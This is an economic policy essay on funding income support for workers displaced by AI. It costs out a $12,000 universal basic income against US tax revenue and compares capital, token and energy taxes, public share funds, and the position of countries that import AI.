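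A more basic objection is that the $50,000 becomes income for other people. Part of it pays for AI, part pays for integration and the rest becomes profit, but the basic model assumes that nobody who receives this money spends any of it on the industry's products. If they spent half of it there, as workers do with their wages, demand would not fall. Owners probably spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, so some loss is plausible, but less than the basic model implies. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider owners who spend some of their profits, and find that the gap narrows but usually remains.

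The model also has only one industry, but few people spend half their income on the products of the industry they work in. When a bank lays off a clerk, the lost spending mostly affects grocers and landlords, not other banks. The paper argues that having several industries would make the problem worse, because layoffs in each would reduce sales in all of them. But the savings from automation would also be spread across industries, so the problem could become either better or worse.

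The most serious weakness is probably the treatment of prices. In the basic model, AI produces exactly what the workers did, so when demand falls, firms sell the same goods for less. Customers gain from the lower prices, but the model measures losses only in profits and money wages. Its benchmark of 25 percent is the level a cartel would choose, and it isn't obvious that society should want the same. The authors acknowledge a version of this point when they consider AI that produces more than people do, in which case their measure understates what people can buy.

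In a real slump, prices often fall too slowly to keep sales up, so firms cut output and lay off more people. That would make lost demand more harmful than the model suggests, but also make a UBI more useful. The model fixes the number of tasks that firms need done, so extra spending cannot create jobs, and the conclusion that a UBI prevents no layoffs follows largely from that assumption. In Kenya, where businesses could expand, extra spending raised the wages of people who had received no transfers. A UBI might likewise save jobs in shops and restaurants without stopping an insurer from automating its claims department.

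## Paying for transfers when wages shrink

Donors or existing budgets paid for the cash pilots, so the pilots tested the effects of giving people money but not of raising taxes to fund it. In a national programme, many people would pay more in extra tax than they got back.

### What $12,000 a year would cost

The United States had 269.8 million residents aged 18 or over in July 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026). Paying each of them $12,000 a year, the amount OpenResearch's recipients got, would cost $3.24 trillion. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) puts federal revenue for the last fiscal year at $5.40 trillion and spending at $7.40 trillion. The payments would therefore equal 60 percent of revenue. Borrowing the money would raise the deficit to about $5.2 trillion, nearly twice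 the pandemic deficit of 2021.

That is the gross cost, the total the government pays out. The net cost is the amount that moves from people who lose from the scheme to people who gain. It is much smaller, because most people would both receive the payment and help fund it. Suppose five adults each get $12,000, paid for by a 20 percent tax on all income.

| Income | Payment | Tax | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
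| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | +$8,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | +$4,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $180,000 | $12,000 | $36,000 | −$24,000 |

The gross cost is $60,000, but only $24,000 moves from one person to another. The other $36,000 goes back to the people who paid it.

A payment that falls with income can have the same effect. The government could pay $12,000 to an adult with no income, reduce the payment by 20 cents for each dollar of income until it reaches zero at $60,000, and tax income above $60,000 at 20 percent. Each of the five adults would end up with as much money as before, but the budget would show $24,000 of spending instead of $60,000.

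The next table applies this to the whole country, assuming that American adults fall into five equal groups with the incomes above. The incomes are invented, but they add up to about half of GDP, which is plausible. The number of unemployed people is the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 6.9 million for November 2026, as given in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

| Who gets up to $12,000 a year | People paid | Yearly cost | Share of federal revenue |
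|---|---|---|---|
| Every adult | 270 million | $3.24 trillion | 60% |
| Adults, less 20 cents per dollar of income | 162 million | $1.29 trillion | 24% |
| Adults, less 50 cents per dollar of income | 108 million | $755 billion | 14% |
| Unemployed people only | 6.9 million | $83 billion | 1.5% |

Net cost is the better measure of what richer people would have to give up, but it doesn't show the effect on incentives. Under both versions of the 20 percent scheme, everyone keeps 20 cents less of each extra dollar they earn. This weakens the incentive to work, a substitution effect that the pilots' cash didn't have. A national programme would therefore probably reduce work more than the pilots did, and with it the income available to tax. The 50-cent version is cheaper, but it takes half of any extra earnings from the poorest workers, much as the negative income tax experiments did.

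Unemployed people are only a rough stand-in for displaced workers, but paying only displaced workers would clearly be far cheaper than paying everyone. Even if unemployment tripled, the cost would be about $250 billion, a thirteenth of what the universal payment would cost. Some targeted aid might pay for itself, as wage insurance seems to have done on a small scale.

### More claims and less tax revenue

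Targeted aid looks affordable partly because most people still earn wages the government can tax. Broad displacement would increase the number of claims while reducing tax revenue.

The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts that wages and salaries will make up 42 percent of GDP in 2026 and domestic corporate profits 11.1 percent. Payroll taxes take about 14 cents per dollar of wages, and the total rises to about 29 cents if three-quarters of individual income tax also falls on wages. Corporate income tax takes only about 11 cents per dollar of profit.

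Now suppose AI moves ten percent of GDP from wages to profits, total output stays the same, and the number of unemployed people rises to 24 million. Each of them gets $12,000 a year.

| Billions of dollars a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 13,440 | 10,240 |
| Profits | 3,552 | 6,752 |
| Tax on wages, at 29% | 3,898 | 2,970 |
| Tax on profits, at 11% | 391 | 743 |
| Payments to unemployed people | 83 | 288 |
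| Left for everything else | 4,206 | 3,425 |

The government has about $780 billion less for everything else. Nearly three-quarters of that shortfall is lost tax revenue, which a budget for only the extra payments to displaced workers would leave out.

The example leaves out the tax that shareholders pay on dividends and capital gains. If that tax raised another 10 cents per dollar of the extra profit, the shortfall would be about $460 billion. But shareholders can often delay tax on gains for years by not selling.

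The money is still in the economy, though. The government could close the $780 billion gap by raising the tax on profits from 11 to about 23 cents per dollar, provided companies didn't move the profits abroad. The main difficulty is that the tax system depends on wages. CBO expects wages to stay at about 42 percent of GDP until 2036, so its forecasts do not help Congress prepare for a fall.

### If AI also raises output

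The example is pessimistic because it holds GDP fixed, while companies would presumably adopt AI to produce more or to cut costs. At the same tax rates and the lower labor share, GDP would have to rise by about 21 percent to close the gap. That would take almost 11 years at the 1.8 percent annual growth that CBO expects, or two years at 10 percent.

Paying $12,000 to every adult without raising tax rates would require GDP to double, which takes 39 years at 1.8 percent growth and a little over seven at 10 percent. This assumes that other spending stays flat and that the payment stays at $12,000, which would then be worth half as much relative to average income as it is now.

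Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity" (Hogg 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). This is a claim about the future, and it is right only if governments tax the kinds of income that grow. Today, a universal payment would cost 91 percent of domestic corporate profits, and corporate tax already takes 11 percent, so no tax on profits alone could pay for it. If GDP doubled and profits reached 21 percent of it, the same payment would cost less than a quarter of profits.

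### Which taxes would last

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses a simple model to compare ways of funding transfers. In the model, production needs physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and instructions, which come from people or AI software. Over time, most of the income goes to whichever input is scarce.

AI software can be copied onto any available chip, so it becomes abundant and its share of income eventually falls to zero. If some essential tasks still need people, human work stays scarce and wages keep a stable share of income. If AI can do everything, chips and robots are the scarce inputs and their owners receive nearly all income.

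| Source of funds for a UBI | If some essential work still needs people | If AI can do all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Reduces income inequality | Still works, on a growing base |
| Tax on AI use | Helps at first, then fades | No lasting effect |
| Tax on land or energy | Weaker effect | Weaker effect |
| Tax on consumption | Weaker effect | Weaker effect |
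| Public ownership of shares | Reduces inequality of wealth and income | Still works |

Each tax also has practical problems. Owners can move capital abroad, so high taxes on it may need international agreement. Governments could make evasion harder by auctioning permits before companies build robots or computing capacity. Nobody can move land, but natural resources earn less than 5 percent of all income, or under $1.6 trillion in the US. Even taxing all of that income would fund less than half of the universal payment.

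Taxes on consumption do less to discourage investment, and other economists whom Growiec and colleagues cite think they should raise much of the revenue during the transition. Paying everyone an equal amount would more than answer the usual objection that these taxes fall hardest on poor people, who spend a larger share of their income. Someone who spends $25,000 a year would pay $5,000 under a 20 percent tax and get $12,000 back. The tax would stop working well if AI systems used much of the economy's output, because that use would not count as consumption by people.

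The model leaves out how people would respond, so it can't show how much investment a high capital tax would prevent. Its ranking also depends heavily on AI software becoming cheap. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, instead assumes that the owners of AI models keep collecting licence fees worth about an eighth of all output, and also considers cases of a quarter and nearly half. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on competition. If many companies sell similar models, the profit goes to the owners of chips or to customers, and a tax on AI use raises little. If two or three companies dominate, the tax could remain a good one for decades.

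#### Taxes on tokens

Several American proposals this year would tax AI use directly, often by the token, the small unit of text that AI companies use to measure usage. According to Wossnig, the investor Mark Cuban has proposed a federal charge per token, and the Michigan Senate candidate Mallory McMorrow has proposed a "Token Tax." Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo has proposed a 10 percent surcharge on token bills, with the money reserved for displaced workers, Wossnig reports. Amodei has suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from model use.

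These rates would raise little compared with the cost of a UBI. Paying each of today's unemployed people $12,000 would require about $830 billion a year of taxable AI spending under Weinberg's surcharge, or about $2.8 trillion under Amodei's levy.

Dave Friedman objects to Cuban's plan because a token is not a unit of value. AI companies could reduce their tax by redefining tokens, and prices fall so quickly that a fixed charge per token would soon be far too high. Charging a percentage of the bill, as Weinberg proposes, would avoid both problems. Friedman also argues that taxing American providers would in effect subsidise foreign ones. Taxing American customers' purchases from any seller would largely solve this problem, although officials would still have to catch people who bought from unregistered sellers abroad.

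Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a tax on data centers' energy use. Energy use is easier to measure, and Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to it, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026). Faivre and Cen also note that a tax is easier to enact than most other AI laws because Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority.

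### Does a UBI by itself reduce inequality?

Growiec and colleagues say that a UBI alone is "neutral for inequality" because giving everyone the same amount doesn't change the variance of incomes (the average squared distance from the mean). The claim is true of the variance in dollars but false by their own measure, which first divides each income by the average so that growth alone doesn't count as more inequality.

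If two people have incomes of $20,000 and $100,000, the average is $60,000 and each is $40,000 away from it, so the scaled variance is (40/60)², or 0.44. If each gets $12,000 from outside, they are still $40,000 from the average, but the average rises to $72,000 and the scaled variance falls to (40/72)², or 0.31.

| | Lower income | Higher income | Gap | Scaled variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No UBI | $20,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 | 0.44 |
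| UBI, money from outside | $32,000 | $112,000 | $80,000 | 0.31 |
| UBI, 20% tax on income | $28,000 | $92,000 | $64,000 | 0.28 |
| UBI, tax of $12,000 each | $20,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 | 0.44 |

The error barely weakens the paper's main argument. A country usually can't fund a UBI from outside, so the effect depends on who pays, and a UBI funded by an equal tax on everyone would achieve nothing. The paper's warning about inflation and growth is also sound. A UBI fixed in dollars would matter less as the economy grew, so it would have to rise with output or with income from capital. Wealthy owners would have a reason to lobby against those increases.

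### Owning shares instead of taxing profits

Universal basic capital gives everyone a share of the income from capital. In most versions, a public fund holds company shares and pays everyone an equal dividend, which rises with profits without any further vote. People must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would gradually become concentrated again.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the largest such proposal in June. His bill would make the biggest American AI companies give half their shares to a public fund. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay a 5 percent dividend, or $1,000 a person. The $1,000 figure is about right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million residents.

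It is also much less than a basic income. At the same 5 percent, paying every adult $12,000 would take a fund of about $65 trillion, twice the country's GDP. Even if the public owned all of these companies at today's implied value, each person would get only about $2,000.

Supporters say the public has already earned a stake in AI companies because the companies trained their models on other people's work. Sanders wants to "reclaim what was stolen from us" (Hale, 2026, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*). James Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate who campaigned on an "AI dividend", said "we want our royalty checks" (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*). Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner.

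One objection is that investors would put less money into AI if they expected the government to take half of it. A one-time transfer can't discourage investments that people have already made, but it could discourage new ones unless investors believed it wouldn't be repeated. A fund that paid 5 percent would also have to sell shares whenever the companies paid out less than that.

The best argument for shares is that they work as insurance. If AI turns out to be less profitable than expected, the dividend will be small, but fewer people will probably have lost their jobs. The insurance fails if AI displaces many workers while competition keeps AI companies' profits low. The gains would then go to insurers, banks and retailers that use AI, or to their customers. A fund that held shares across the whole economy would protect people better than one limited to AI companies.

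### What AI company leaders propose

Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all expect AI to require large new transfers, but they differ on how to pay for them. The quotations below come from Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026).

Amodei thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI "permanently drives down the demand for labor". In that case, he thinks taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund a universal basic income. Before that point, he favors wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs.

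Altman said in May that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough. He prefers public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a claim on computing capacity. That claim would be well chosen if chips become the bottleneck, as Growiec and colleagues expect, because computing capacity would then be scarce. But each person should get a share of total capacity, because a fixed amount of computing loses value as chips improve.

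Musk predicts that work will be optional within 10 to 20 years and that "there will be universal high income". This is more a prediction of abundance than a plan, and it leaves open who would own the robots and why the owners would share the output.

Some supporters of basic income distrust these endorsements. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, warns that a guaranteed payment could win public acceptance of disruption while ownership stays with a few companies. This suspicion is reasonable, but it counts more against particular plans than against payments in general. A plan whose author proposes taxing their own company deserves more credit than one that names no source of money.

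### Countries that lose jobs but host no AI companies

Most of these proposals assume that the government can tax the AI companies. When a country imports AI, part of the money that used to pay wages goes abroad as licence fees.

Suppose a British insurer spends £4 million a year on claims handlers, and about a third of that goes to the government in tax, a share Wossnig gives as typical of rich countries. If an American company's AI then does the work for £1.5 million, the insurer's profit rises by £2.5 million. A 25 percent corporate tax on that raises £625,000, less than half of the £1.3 million in tax the government loses. The insurer deducts the licence fee as a business cost, so Britain collects no corporate tax on it. If the AI company later raises its price to £3.5 million, the insurer's extra profit shrinks to £500,000 and the tax on it to £125,000.

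Wossnig concludes that such a country should tax the fee, either as it goes abroad or through a tax on the AI company's local sales. A 20 percent tax would raise £300,000 at the lower price and £700,000 at the higher one. The AI company might pass the tax on to the insurer, but this would be harder if it already charged as much as customers would pay. Its home government might also retaliate. A wealth tax on British residents would miss the foreign owners, and in Wossnig's main simulation foreigners come to own about 70 percent of the capital stock.

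Inequality statistics could hide this loss. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, sending AI income abroad makes a country's residents poorer, but it also makes them more equal because the biggest winners are no longer among them.

Politicians in countries that import AI have begun to discuss the problem. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) argues for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help to build AI and share the wealth from it. Britain could tax domestic data centers, but the income from a foreign model running in them could still go abroad. In *AI, the Future of Work*, Mureithi (2026) reports that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has said the question of basic income deserves serious consideration, and that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested it could cushion the disruption. None of these ideas is a funded plan. The head of Germany's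 employment agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and create a similar number, which would make retraining more urgent than a universal payment.

Countries that sell office work to foreigners are in the worst position. If an American bank replaces a call center in Manila with American AI, the Philippines loses the wages and the tax on them, and it has no outgoing license fee or local sale to tax instead. It could share in the gains only if it already owned shares in foreign companies or if richer countries chose to send some of the money abroad.
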